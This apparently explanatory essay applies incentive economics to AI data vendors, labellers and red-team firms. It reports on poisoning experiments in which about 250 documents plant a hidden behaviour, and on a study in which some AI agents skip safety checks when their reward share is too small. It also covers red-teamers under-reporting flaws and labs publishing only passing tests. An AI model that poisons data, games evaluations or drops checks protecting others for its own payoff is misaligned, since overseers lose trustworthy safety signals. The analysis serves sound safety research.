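Liu and colleagues also studied golden questions, the hidden tasks with known answers. They argue that a good one has a clear answer, because getting a debatable question "wrong" proves little. It should also look just like ordinary work, so that workers can't save their care for it. To find candidates, they use a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer, and pick the items with the most certain predictions. Experts can then remove the bad ones. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred questions, because workers can exploit a small set.

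They tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person chose the safer of two answers on nine items, two of which were golden questions. Anyone who got both golden questions right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys.

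| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven items: people who got both golden questions right | People who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like ordinary work | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Tells the worker what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good workers from bad ones somewhat better than the ordinary attention checks did, with a gap of 11.1 percentage points against 7.0. This is evidence that golden questions help a lab identify careful workers, but not that they make anyone more careful, because everyone in the experiment faced golden questions and could earn the same bonus. The comparison was slightly unfair to the ordinary attention checks. One of them added a line telling people to select a reply that explained how to hurt a former partner through social media, so anyone who missed that line but followed the study's main instruction, to choose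 the safer reply, would have failed.

A bigger difficulty for safety work is that the items a reward model is most certain about tend to be easy. A vendor could get them all right and still get borderline questions about doses wrong. A worker who pastes every item into a chatbot would probably get the easy ones right too.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies a similar case, in which the lab gives workers an AI assistant and pays them to correct its mistakes. If the assistant is wrong with probability p, a worker's effort affects the result only on that share of the tasks, so the lab must offer a larger reward to get the same effort as the assistant improves. In the simplest version of the model, effort runs from 0 to 1 and equals the reward for a correct answer multiplied by p. To get an effort of one half, the lab must offer a reward of 5 if the assistant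 is wrong 10% of the time, and 500 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy can stop this growth in cost, though more elaborate rules might slow it. The proof covers ordinary golden questions and payment for agreeing with other workers, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists as one method for questions with no checkable answer.

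Their solution is for the lab to plant wrong AI answers in a small random share of tasks and pay the worker a bonus for catching them. In the simple version, the worker's effort equals the share of tasks with planted mistakes multiplied by the bonus, however good the AI is. Planting mistakes in 5% of tasks and paying a bonus of 10 gives an effort of one half. For the overdose batch, the lab could change a dose in a draft answer and see who notices.

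Planted mistakes work only if workers can't recognise them. The method is also harder to use when workers secretly use their own chatbot, because the lab can't alter that chatbot's answers. The lab would then have to find questions that chatbots get wrong, which Yin and colleagues consider less ideal because it can distort the mix of tasks. Even so, such questions are better golden questions for safety work than ones on which a model is already certain.

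### Why a random audit misses rare cases

*How Humans Help LLMs* assumes that a worker is equally careful on every item. This is a poor assumption for safety, because dangerous items may be rare and may also be harder or more expensive to do properly.

Suppose that 1% of the items in a large delivery are safety-critical, and the vendor gets every one of them wrong but everything else right. The vendor's overall accuracy is 99%, which would satisfy a contract that required 98%. If the lab checks 100 items at random, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them is safety-critical. With 300 items, the chance is 5%. More realistically, the vendor might get one in five of the safety-critical items wrong, and then even a fairly large random audit would often find none of those errors.

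| Items the lab checks | Chance of finding no safety error if the vendor gets all safety-critical items wrong | Chance if it gets one in five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 37% | 82% |
| 300 at random | 5% | 55% |
| 1,000 at random | Less than 0.01% | 14% |
| 20 chosen from the safety-critical items | 0% | 1% |

Checking 20 safety-critical items reveals more than checking 1,000 random items, because a random audit would need about 2,000 items to include 20 safety-critical ones.

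A lab that audits a vendor's work needs to record what kind of errors it finds, as well as how many. If 1% of items are safety-critical and a vendor gets all of those wrong but the rest right, a random audit of 300 items would find three errors on average. If the lab records only the total, the vendor will look careful. The lab should therefore score safety-critical items separately.

Separate scoring also changes what the vendor earns by being careful. A delivery might contain 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are safety-critical and need a specialist who adds $30 to the cost of each. If the lab pays a bonus of $10,000 for every percentage point of overall accuracy, getting all the safety-critical items right instead of all wrong would raise accuracy by one point. The vendor would spend $30,000 on specialists to earn $10,000, a loss of $20,000. If the safety-critical items instead counted for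 half the score and the bonus were only $1,000 a point, the same improvement would raise the score by 50 points and earn the vendor $50,000, which is $20,000 more than the specialists cost.

The lab must find safety-critical items before it can oversample them. It could use keywords or a classifier, but an audit that relied entirely on these would miss whatever they missed, so some checks should still be random. The lab also has to adjust for the oversampling when it estimates the overall error rate. The new bonus, however, gives the vendor much less reason to do the 99,000 ordinary items well, because one more point of accuracy on them used to earn it $9,900 and now earns it $500.

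### Pay for speed, and care suffers

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study this side effect in general. In their main model, an agent divides limited attention among several tasks, so a stronger reward for one draws attention away from the others. Their examples include factory workers who make more goods of lower quality when paid by the piece, and teachers who drill pupils for tests if their pay depends on test scores.

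The same thing can happen in labelling. Suppose a worker earns $5 per item. Skimming the two answers takes ten minutes and reading them properly takes twenty, so skimming pays $30 an hour and reading pays $15. If the lab can count finished items but can't see how carefully the worker read the answers, raising the price per item only makes skimming more attractive.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the rewards should be for the parts that compete with it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure output perfectly. This is consistent with the moral hazard model, in which a fixed fee gets the minimum effort, if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Holmström allows for this in his lecture by treating effort as a burden only beyond some base level. He also cites the American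 bank Wells Fargo, where strong sales incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts.

Reports from labelling projects describe heavy pressure to work fast. A Guardian investigation, reposted by Casilli (2025) in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*, includes a woman who rated answers from Google's Gemini models through the contractor GlobalLogic. Six months into the job, she was given 15 minutes per task instead of 30 to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words or more. Ten of Google's raters told the newspaper they had grown disillusioned with the job. They worked in isolation, faced ever tighter deadlines and felt they were putting out an unsafe product. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, one had to work on chemotherapy options for bladder cancer while under pressure to go faster. Google replied that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect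 its models. If so, careless ratings would mainly make it harder for Google to know whether its products are safe, which is also a serious problem.

Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* describes a lawsuit in which a worker accuses the company of setting near-impossible time limits that led to docked pay. Victoria, whose client withheld pay for tasks that ran over time, told Bianet that the project's workforce also tripled. She went from billing 20 hours a week to three hours in her final two weeks, because others took new tasks within seconds. If she paused to think about a difficult answer, she could lose the pay for that task and the chance of getting another. But her colleagues also worried that one badly rated task would get them removed, which gave them some reason to be careful.

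The website AI Productivity describes a pay cut at Mercor connected with a project called Musen, which had employed about 5,000 people. Mercor justified the lower rate by saying that the new project offered steadier work and let people work more hours. A lower hourly wage doesn't reward haste, but it makes the job less worth keeping. That weakens the threat of dismissal, and the people with the best alternatives, who may be the best experts, are likely to leave first.

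These reports are good evidence that the conditions in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model exist, but they don't show how much harm those conditions do. Nobody has published error rates from the same project before and after a cut in the time limit, and some tasks may have needed only 15 minutes.

The reports also show that pressure to skimp can come from the lab rather than the vendor. Victoria's time limit came from the client. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that people who rated answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes for each. Under Google's own guidelines, they did not need to do "a rigorous fact check", although some of the answers allegedly concerned high-stakes subjects. A vendor that follows such instructions is doing what the lab asked, so no bonus scheme for vendors will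 fix the problem.

A lab can reduce the pressure to rush by paying workers for their time. Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes a Google DeepMind policy of always doing so unless there is clear evidence of fraud. The policy also bans rejecting large numbers of tasks at once without a reason, a practice that often costs workers their wages. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage. But if the vendor still earns a fixed price per item, its managers have the same reason to hurry workers.

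Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting work according to how easy it is to measure. A lab could pay per item for simple tagging and give the overdose questions to different people, who are paid by the hour and have no quota. Their theory suggests using employees when performance is hard to measure, and they cite evidence that electronics firms tend to employ their own salespeople in such cases. By this reasoning, labs should keep their hardest safety judgements in-house. Labs do build some RL environments themselves, but Barber and Denain heard that they do so for reasons of confidentiality, expertise and cost.

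### Is reputation enough?

Vendors depend on repeat business, and one that delivers bad safety data will lose the client. Fear of this should keep a vendor careful, so perhaps a lab doesn't need clever contracts. Losing a single client can greatly reduce a vendor's revenue, as when Appen lost about 30% of its revenue when Google left.

But the vendor will weigh that loss by the chance that the lab notices the problem and traces it to the vendor. In the pharmacist example, losing the client would cost the vendor $500,000, and the vendor still skipped a $20,000 review. The vendor would break even on the review only if the lab traced half of all defects instead of a tenth. If the lab still traced only a tenth, losing the client would have to cost the vendor $2.5 million for the review to break even.

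Reputation should do most to make vendors careful where faults show up quickly. If a lab trains a model on a copy of a website that crashes, it can find the fault in its own records and buy the next copy from another vendor. Mistakes in a few hundred rare safety items in a preference dataset don't show up this way, so the lab may order from the same vendor again.

The timing of Google's departure from Scale AI suggests that Google left because it feared exposing its plans, not because of a safety defect or Scale's bad reputation. The spam in Bulba Experts dates from 2023 and early 2024, but Google moved to leave only after Scale's deal with Meta in June 2025. That deal gave Meta, one of Google's main competitors, almost half of a company that held Google's confidential guidelines.

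Quality may still have played some part. Inc. published its investigation of the spam in the same month as the Meta deal, and Google may have had complaints that it never made public. Fear of losing Google may also have led Scale to clean up the programme before then. But if Google knew about the spam at the time, it tolerated it for more than a year. If it didn't know, the threat of leaving couldn't have done much to prevent the spam. The case is therefore much better evidence that labs will leave a vendor over confidentiality than over safety.

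Even a failure to protect confidential data may not hurt a vendor much when its services are scarce. Mercor's 2026 security breach led Meta to pause its work with the company and brought several lawsuits in April. But by June, according to Bianet, Mercor's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, up from $760 million four months earlier. Demand so far exceeded what Mercor could deliver that it could expect other clients to replace any that left.

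## Does adding vendors weaken each one's effort?

A lab that can't tell how careful a vendor is might hire three and have them all check the same batch. A dangerous answer about overdoses would then have to get past three firms. But each firm may check less carefully if it knows that two others are checking too.

### Three vendors and one defect

Suppose a defect in the batch will cost 100 (in thousands of dollars) if nobody catches it. Each of three vendors chooses how carefully to check. Catching the defect with probability p costs a vendor 100p², so a 10% chance costs 1 and a 50% chance costs 25. The vendors succeed or fail independently, so if each catches the defect with probability p, it escapes all three with probability (1 − p)³.

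A single owner of all three vendors would minimise the expected loss plus the cost of checking, 100(1 − p)³ + 300p². This total is lowest when (1 − p)² = 2p, which gives p = 0.268. The defect then escapes 39% of the time, which the owner accepts because checking harder would cost more than it saved.

In the next case, the vendors are separate firms and each must pay a third of the loss. If the other two each catch the defect with probability q, a vendor chooses its own probability p to minimise (100/3)(1 − p)(1 − q)² + 100p². All three face the same choice and settle on the same p, which satisfies (1 − p)² = 6p. Each now catches the defect with probability 0.127, and it escapes 67% of the time. This is free riding, because a vendor pays the full cost of its extra checking but two-thirds of the benefit goes to the other firms.

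A single vendor that bears the whole loss minimises 100(1 − p) + 100p² and chooses p = 0.5. If each of three vendors must pay the whole 100, each minimises 100(1 − p)(1 − q)² + 100p². When all three choose the same p, this gives (1 − p)² = 2p, the same level of care that a single owner of all three would choose.

| Arrangement | Chance that each vendor catches the defect | Chance that it escapes | Expected loss plus checking |
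|---|---|---|---|
| Three vendors, best joint choice | 26.8% | 39% | 61 |
| Three vendors, each pays a third of the loss | 12.7% | 67% | 71 |
| One vendor, pays the whole loss | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| Three vendors, each pays the whole loss | 26.8% | 39% | 61 |

More defects escape when three vendors share the loss than when one vendor bears it alone, but the total cost is slightly lower because the three together spend only about 5 on checking, compared with 25 for the single vendor. A lab that counts only escaped defects could therefore reject the cheaper arrangement.

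This assumes that the 100 covers all the harm from a defect, including harm to users. If a defect caused more than about 122 in harm while the vendors still paid only 100, the single vendor would be the better choice.

### Why dividing the loss differently doesn't help

The vendors could split the loss unequally, or agree that each pays more as the damage grows. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) shows that if only a team's joint result is visible and its members divide exactly that result among themselves, then in general no sharing rule will get the best level of effort from all of them.

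A vendor will put in full effort only if it gains a dollar whenever its effort adds a dollar to the result. For three vendors to face this incentive, their combined pay must rise by three dollars when the result improves by one, but they have only one extra dollar to divide.

That argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly. Border's (2004) notes on Holmstrom's paper, *Moral hazard in teams*, give a proof that also covers rules with sudden jumps. Suppose one of the three vendors slacks a little and the result falls by a small amount, ε. Nobody can tell who slacked, so the rule must cut each vendor's pay by enough to have deterred that vendor from slacking. Near the best level of effort, a vendor saves about as much by slacking as the team loses, so each cut must be about ε and the total about 3ε. But if the vendors share exactly what the team produces, their total pay falls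 by only ε.

The proof assumes that the result is a single number that rises steadily with effort and isn't affected by luck. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that exact sharing can usually work if the result is measured in enough separate ways. The number of measurements must exceed the total number of effort choices divided by one less than the number of members. For three vendors with one effort choice each, this is 3/2, so two measurements could be enough. A lab might separately measure how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice and how often it refuses harmless questions. If each vendor's work affected the two measurements in different proportions, the pattern would reveal something about who had slacked. Luck affects real measurements, which would make the pattern harder to interpret.

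Holmstrom's remedy is to bring in an outsider who can withhold money from the team. Suppose three vendors' joint work is worth 100 when they all do their best, and doing so costs each of them 20. The outsider pays each vendor 25 if the result is worth the full 100, and nothing if it falls even slightly short. A vendor that slacks saves at most 20 and loses 25, so none of them will. The threatened cuts can add up to more than the value lost to slacking because the outsider keeps whatever the vendors don't receive.

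VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that such a harsh penalty fails once there is uncertainty about how effort becomes results. In the three-vendor example, luck affects the result, and charging each firm the whole loss still works only because these firms care about average cost and not about risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, shows that Holmström's remedy doesn't generally achieve the best effort when members dislike risk. He also describes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the result is poor. It needs no outsider, because the spared member can receive what the others lose.

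Charging each vendor the whole loss would also cause practical problems. Each vendor would expect to pay 39 in penalties and spend 7 on checking, so it would want a fee of at least 46. The lab would collect 300 whenever a defect escaped but lose only 100, so it would profit from escaped defects. It might then check less carefully itself, or blame the vendors for problems it had caused. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* notes a similar danger, that someone who will receive a large enough payment for an injury may seek to be injured. The extra money could go to a third party instead, but vendors would still have to be able to pay it.

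A lab might also be unwilling to punish three firms when at most one was to blame. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, model a manager who dislikes blaming people who aren't really responsible. When she makes a whole team responsible and it fails, she can't tell who should have acted, so she blames nobody. The members expect this and do nothing. If she names one member in advance and exempts the others from blame, her threat to blame that member for a failure becomes believable, because she knows who should have acted.

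In this model, the named member succeeds by getting help from colleagues who feel committed to one another. Rival vendors probably feel less committed to each other, so a lab that makes one vendor accountable for all the overdose data should give that vendor the power to inspect and reject the others' work.

Some evidence from software suggests that naming one person helps. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes an experiment with 12,500 programmers who submitted changes for colleagues to review. In one condition, when a programmer asked only a group to review a change, the system also picked one of the three most suitable people at random. This reduced the bystander effect, in which people in a group leave a job to each other. The goal was faster reviews, so the experiment is weak evidence about how many faults a named reviewer would find.

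### How the vendors' efforts combine

The three vendors above all check the same thing, but pipelines combine effort in other ways too. Varian compares three cases. Safety depends on the sum of everyone's effort in the total-effort case, on whoever tries least in the weakest-link case, and on whoever tries hardest in the best-shot case.

An example with two teams, A and B, shows the differences. A safe model is worth 10 to A and 5 to B, and each unit of effort costs either team 1. The model fails with probability e⁻ˣ, where x is the effort that counts, so each unit of x cuts the remaining risk by 63%. Working alone, A would stop when the risk fell to 10% and B would stop at 20%, because further effort would cost them more than it gained.

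| Case | Example in a data pipeline | Chance of failure if each team decides for itself | Chance of failure under the best joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Several teams search one model for weaknesses, and their hours add up | 10% | 6.7% |
| Weakest link | Vendors supply separate batches, and one bad batch can spoil the model | 20% or more | 13.3% |
| Best shot | One skilled red-teamer's discovery is enough for the lab to fix a flaw | 10% (or 20%) | 6.7% |

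In the total-effort case, A does all the work and B does none. Once A has brought the risk down to 10%, further effort isn't worth it to B. The split is this extreme because each unit of effort costs the same. In the three-vendor example, the first bit of checking costs very little, so every vendor does some.

The weakest-link case is different because extra care is wasted unless everyone matches it. If B will go no further than 20%, A has no reason to either. Any lower level of effort can also be stable, since neither team gains by raising its effort alone. Varian considers the best of these outcomes the most likely.

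Laboratory experiments suggest that high effort is harder to sustain in large groups. Pairs of players often reach the best outcome, but groups of 14 to 16 have quickly slid towards the worst. Researchers have kept larger groups at high effort by starting small and adding a few players at a time, provided the newcomers could see how the group had behaved before. By analogy, an AI lab might do better to add vendors gradually and show new ones the existing vendors' record of careful work, though nobody appears to have tried this.

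Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to total effort, with the more motivated team doing everything. But with these numbers, it is also stable for B to do all the work. If B has already brought the risk down to 20%, A gets a benefit of 8 without doing any work. To reduce the risk further, A would have to start from scratch, which would leave it with about 6.7 after costs. So A stays out, even though it cares twice as much. A lab that hires a famous red-teaming firm alongside a cheaper one therefore can't assume that the famous firm will look harder.

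The order of work also matters in a total-effort task if the second team can see what the first has done. If A goes first, it may leave the job to B, and the risk stays at 20%. If B goes first and does nothing, A will still bring the risk down to 10%. Varian therefore recommends that the team with less to gain relative to its costs go first. Data pipelines usually run in this order, with the vendor working before the lab, whose name is on the model. The drawback is that the vendor can leave the checking to the lab.

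When participants' costs differ, adding more of them can improve or harm safety. It improves safety when safety depends on total effort, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can check very cheaply. When safety depends on the weakest link, it does harm, since the group is also more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive. Varian finds that if participants are identical, their number doesn't change the outcome they settle on in either case.

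Whether extra vendors act as searchers or links depends on how the lab divides the job. If three vendors check the same overdose answers, the lab has three chances to catch a mistake. If each vendor instead labels a third of the answers and nobody else checks them, a mistake by any one of them can get through. In poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour, which suggests that deliberate tampering is close to the weakest-link case. Ordinary labelling errors are probably closer to the total-effort case, since good data can partly dilute bad data.

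### When an extra check makes things worse

In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that posting more guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Guards might rely on one another, a shared weakness might defeat all of them, or managers might take more risks because they felt protected. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modeled the first of these problems. In the model, several monitors watch for an error, and each receives the full punishment if it gets through.

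Adding a monitor always makes each one less careful, because the others are more likely to catch an error, but it also adds another chance to catch it. Cheng finds that the extra monitor makes the system more reliable only if the elasticity of marginal monitoring cost is above 1. This elasticity measures how quickly the savings from slacking shrink as a monitor slacks more. If they shrink too slowly, monitors slack so much that the group catches fewer errors than before.

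In the three-vendor example, the elasticity is (1 − p)/p, which is above 1 when each vendor catches fewer than half of defects. The table shows how often a defect escapes as the lab adds vendors.

| Number of vendors | They share a loss of 100 | Each pays the full loss of 100 | Each pays the full loss of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 64% | 44% | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 39% | 30% |
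| 10 | 69% | 23% | 18% |

When the loss is 150, a single vendor catches 75% of defects. With two vendors, each catches only 43%, so more defects escape. Adding a third reduces the number that escape, but the lab needs five vendors before fewer escape than with one. This follows from Cheng's condition. A very careful vendor can cut its effort by more than one that was already doing little.

These extra escapes can be worth accepting. If each vendor pays the full 150, having two vendors lowers the expected loss plus the cost of checking from 94 to 86, because two moderate checks cost much less than one thorough check. If the vendors only share the loss, more defects escape with each vendor added.

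Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, reach a similar result for company accounts. In their model, a big and a small audit firm working on the same audit can produce worse evidence than a single firm because of free riding. The arrangement resembles a lab pairing a large vendor with a small one, but this result is also theoretical. Simulations in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three concerns about guards. Bunn replies in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that more guards could still bring a large benefit, and that such arguments show only that the number needs careful thought.

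### What people do when someone else also checks

Experiments on human inspectors mostly support Bunn's view. In Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people searched images for rare targets in a task modelled on breast-cancer screening. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other.

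In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked, and neither inspector reduced their effort. The pairs spent more time, covered more of the images and found more targets than people working alone, though they also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the second inspector could see the first one's marks and spent significantly less time searching, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

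People don't always put in less effort when they share a task. Cymek describes an earlier study of a simulated chemical plant, in which two people working at the same time slacked so much that together they checked about as many of the automatic system's decisions as one person did alone. In another study, people who checked a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not slack.

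A reliable machine can have the same effect. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that had correctly marked almost 95% of the defects. Near the end, the robot missed five defects. Students who worked alone found 4.2 of the five on average, while those who followed the robot found 3.3. The second group still searched nearly all of each board, took their time and believed they were trying hard. A lab that recorded only how long its vendor's workers spent on each item would miss a difference like this.

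For the overdose batch, the lab should hide the first vendor's judgements from the second, and hide any AI screening results from both until they have made their own judgements. The lab would have to pay for the extra false alarms. It could then send a specialist only the items on which the vendors disagreed.

### Checks that fail together

Cymek also gives the calculation that makes extra checks look attractive. If one inspector finds 70% of faults, two independent inspectors will find 91% and three will find 97.3%. Two vendors that work from the same guidelines are not independent in this sense.

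Suppose that a fifth of all defects come from an error in the lab's own guide, such as an outdated safe dose. No vendor that follows the guide will catch these. If each vendor finds 70% of all defects, it must find 87.5% of those that don't come from the guide. Two vendors together will find 78.8% of all defects and three will find 79.8%, but no number of vendors will find more than 80%. One pharmacist who is free to question the guide might help more than ten extra vendors, because the pharmacist could catch errors in the guide itself.

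Chehbouni and colleagues' audit of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset found a defect that extra vendors would have missed. Workers picked the more harmful of two answers, as instructed, and the dataset recorded the other as preferred, even though many of those answers were harmful too. Vendors can also fail together if their workers secretly use the same chatbot, or if the same person works for several of them.

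Extra checks help most when the checkers look for different things. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, a law article on rules that both public agencies and private parties can enforce, argues that overlap can correct errors and make up for limited resources if the enforcers are diverse. A lab could, for example, have one vendor label answers, another write questions meant to get past the filter, and a pharmacist read the guide. Each would then have less reason to think someone else was already doing their job.

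### Using vendors to judge each other

A second vendor can also make the first more careful, because the lab can compare their work. Suppose a vendor gets only 82% of a batch right. The questions may have been hard, or its workers may have been careless. If another vendor gets 91% on the same questions, carelessness is the more likely explanation.

Under Holmström's informativeness principle, such comparisons are useful if a rival's result gives information about the luck that affected both firms. Suppose a batch's difficulty typically moves every vendor's score by 3 percentage points, and a vendor's own luck moves it by 1. The variance of one vendor's score is then 10 (3² + 1²), but the variance of the difference between two vendors' scores is only 2 (1² + 1²), because the difficulty cancels out. The lab can therefore detect a much smaller difference in care by comparing vendors.

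Holmstrom concluded in 1982 that competition is useful only for the information it provides. If two vendors label different kinds of questions, as Scale AI and Translated did for Nvidia, the lab learns little from ranking them.

However, Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can harm their cooperation or lead them to collude. If pay depends only on the gap between two vendors, both can cut their checking equally without losing money. A vendor that finds a mistake in the shared guide might also keep quiet while its rival gets those questions wrong. Golden questions, which have fixed answers, would reveal a joint decline in care.

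*Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) makes a case for the opposite arrangement, in which a vendor earns more when the other vendor also does well. Suppose that careful work costs each vendor 0.25 and always succeeds, and that each success is worth 1 to the lab. The lab could pay each vendor 0.5 for its own success, or pay each of them 0.5 only if both succeed. The lab worries that the vendors know a shortcut that costs nothing and works slightly more than half the time. If they do, they would take it under either contract, and the lab would keep about 0.25 per vendor under the first and 0.375 under the second, because it would pay less often. Joint pay saves the lab money in this example without making the vendors more careful.

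### Competing for the next contract

A vendor that expects the lab to give the next contract to the best performer has a reason to be careful even if nobody traces a particular defect to it. Some Chinese labs now appear to apply this pressure. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), model developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy and to run ablations, which compare a model's results with and without a particular dataset. They blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be very poor. An ablation is one of the few ways to judge a single vendor's contribution to a finished model, but it is likely to miss a few hundred bad safety items that don't change the overall score.

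The same article relays reports that some vendors compete in less healthy ways, by buying test questions to raise a model's ranking or having experts put their names to machine-generated data. Competition encourages whatever the lab rewards, which may not be careful work. Workers on Victoria's project, which bianet describes, had to compete for tasks by being quick.

Adding competitors can also weaken each one's effort. In a standard model of contests, a vendor's chance of winning equals its share of the vendors' total spending on quality. If n vendors compete for a contract worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n². For a $900,000 contract, each vendor spends $225,000 if there are two, $200,000 if there are three and $81,000 if there are ten. Total spending still rises, from $450,000 with two vendors to $810,000 with ten. The lab benefits from that increase if all ten check the same items, but if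 each labels its own batch, the average batch gets less care.

Competition is weaker still when vendors have more work than they can handle, as Mercor does. Mercor also plans to depend less on the labs. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects makers of foundation models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, down from about 91%. If that happens, losing one lab would hurt Mercor less, so a lab's threat to leave would give it less reason to be careful.

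### Evidence from AI work

Most of what this theory predicts for data vendors is still inferred. The results on sharing losses, weakest links and extra monitors come from mathematical models, and the inspection experiments used students and other volunteers rather than firms that could lose contracts.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults that three independent reviewers had let through, which is some evidence that several reviews can fail in real AI data work. The reviewers may have relied on one another, which would be free riding, but they may instead have lacked time or shared the same blind spots. The audit doesn't show which explanation is correct.

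There is more direct evidence on AI models, which labs and vendors increasingly use as checkers. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) presents a game based on Holmstrom's theory. An AI agent can either answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and pay a fee to discover a hidden danger to another agent. In one version, discovering the danger always gains the team 1 in total. If the fee is 0.10, the agent gives up 0.45 by checking, so checking is worthwhile for the team. But the agent itself comes out ahead only if it receives more than 45% of the team's gain, so it would lose by checking if it shared the gain equally with two others.

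Some models followed this incentive almost exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was slightly too small to justify checking, and always checked when its share was slightly larger than necessary. But Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46.3% of the cases where it would lose more than it gained by checking, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9%. The models understood the payoffs, and in some explanations they acknowledged the loss but gave priority to protecting the other agent.

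Fable 5 was much less willing to check in another version, where it played the whole game without scripted partners. It checked 55.6% of the time when checking was free, and only 5.6% when the fee was 0.15. So a lab that uses several AI checkers can't assume that they will ignore incentives, or that a model that keeps checking in one setup will do so in another.

A lab could run a similar test on its vendors by planting the same mistakes in batches for several firms. It would tell some firms that they were the only check and others that two more firms would check the same items, then compare how many mistakes each group caught. No lab appears to have published such a test.

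## Do testers and data workers have reason to report what they find?

Finding a defect helps only if the person who finds it tells someone who can fix it. Red-team firms and data workers often see problems first, but a firm that reports one may lose its next contract, and a worker who does so may lose her job.

### How a lab's terms shape a red-team report

The lab usually chooses the red-team firm, pays it, decides what it may test and controls what it may publish. This can make the firm lenient, but a lab that commissions a private test generally wants to hear about flaws, because they are easier to fix before release. The lab welcomes honest findings less when they would delay the release, or when it plans to cite the test as evidence that its model is safe.

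Suppose a firm makes $200,000 a year from testing the overdose chatbot. A week before launch, it finds a wording that gets the chatbot to recommend dangerous doses. If the firm calls the flaw serious, the lab becomes 20 percentage points more likely to hire someone else next year, an expected loss of $40,000. If it calls the flaw minor, it has a 5% chance of being exposed and losing $500,000 in other business, an expected loss of $25,000. A firm that cared only about money would call it minor. If someone other than the lab chose next year's tester, reporting the flaw honestly would no longer cost the firm that $40,000.

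How a lab pays a testing firm affects what the firm looks for. A firm paid per flaw has reason to collect many minor ones, while one paid a fixed price to run a list of attacks has reason to stop at the end of the list. A lab may need only one report to fix a dangerous flaw, so it should pay far more for one serious flaw than for several trivial ones.

The scope of a test can matter more than the tester's effort. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 5,000 attempts. A firm with time for 2,000 attempts has a 67% chance of seeing no dangerous answer, while a firm with time for 20,000 has a 2% chance. Either firm could honestly report that it found nothing. A lab can also restrict the test to a version of the model with every safeguard switched on. The tester then learns whether the safeguards stop its own attacks, but not what the model could do for someone who got around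 them.

A lab that controls which test results are published can mislead the public even when every tester is honest. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing any one firm's test, and the lab hires four firms that work independently. There is a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) that at least one firm will pass the model. If the lab publishes only passing results, readers can't judge them without knowing how many firms the lab hired.

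### Vendors that sell both training data and tests

Some data vendors also evaluate models. In April 2026, Sama described data annotation and model evaluation as its core business, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). If one firm labels the overdose answers and then tests the chatbot, any dangerous answer it finds may be evidence of its own bad work. Its testers may also miss mistakes because they learned from the same faulty guide as its labellers. But a firm with data to sell can gain by exaggerating weaknesses that its data could fix.

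Scale AI sells training data and also ranks models on its own tests. When it launched its SEAL leaderboards in 2024, it said it kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. This is a reasonable answer to the risk that labs will prepare their models for the test, but it doesn't address the risk that Scale's own data business will learn what scores well on the tests. A lab would need proof that the two teams were separate. Meta's stake in Scale also gives outsiders reason to check the rankings, though it is not evidence that Scale has favoured anyone.

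### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they inspect, which were factories rather than AI labs.

Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. The type of auditor in the study could work for one plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. This suggests that many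 auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

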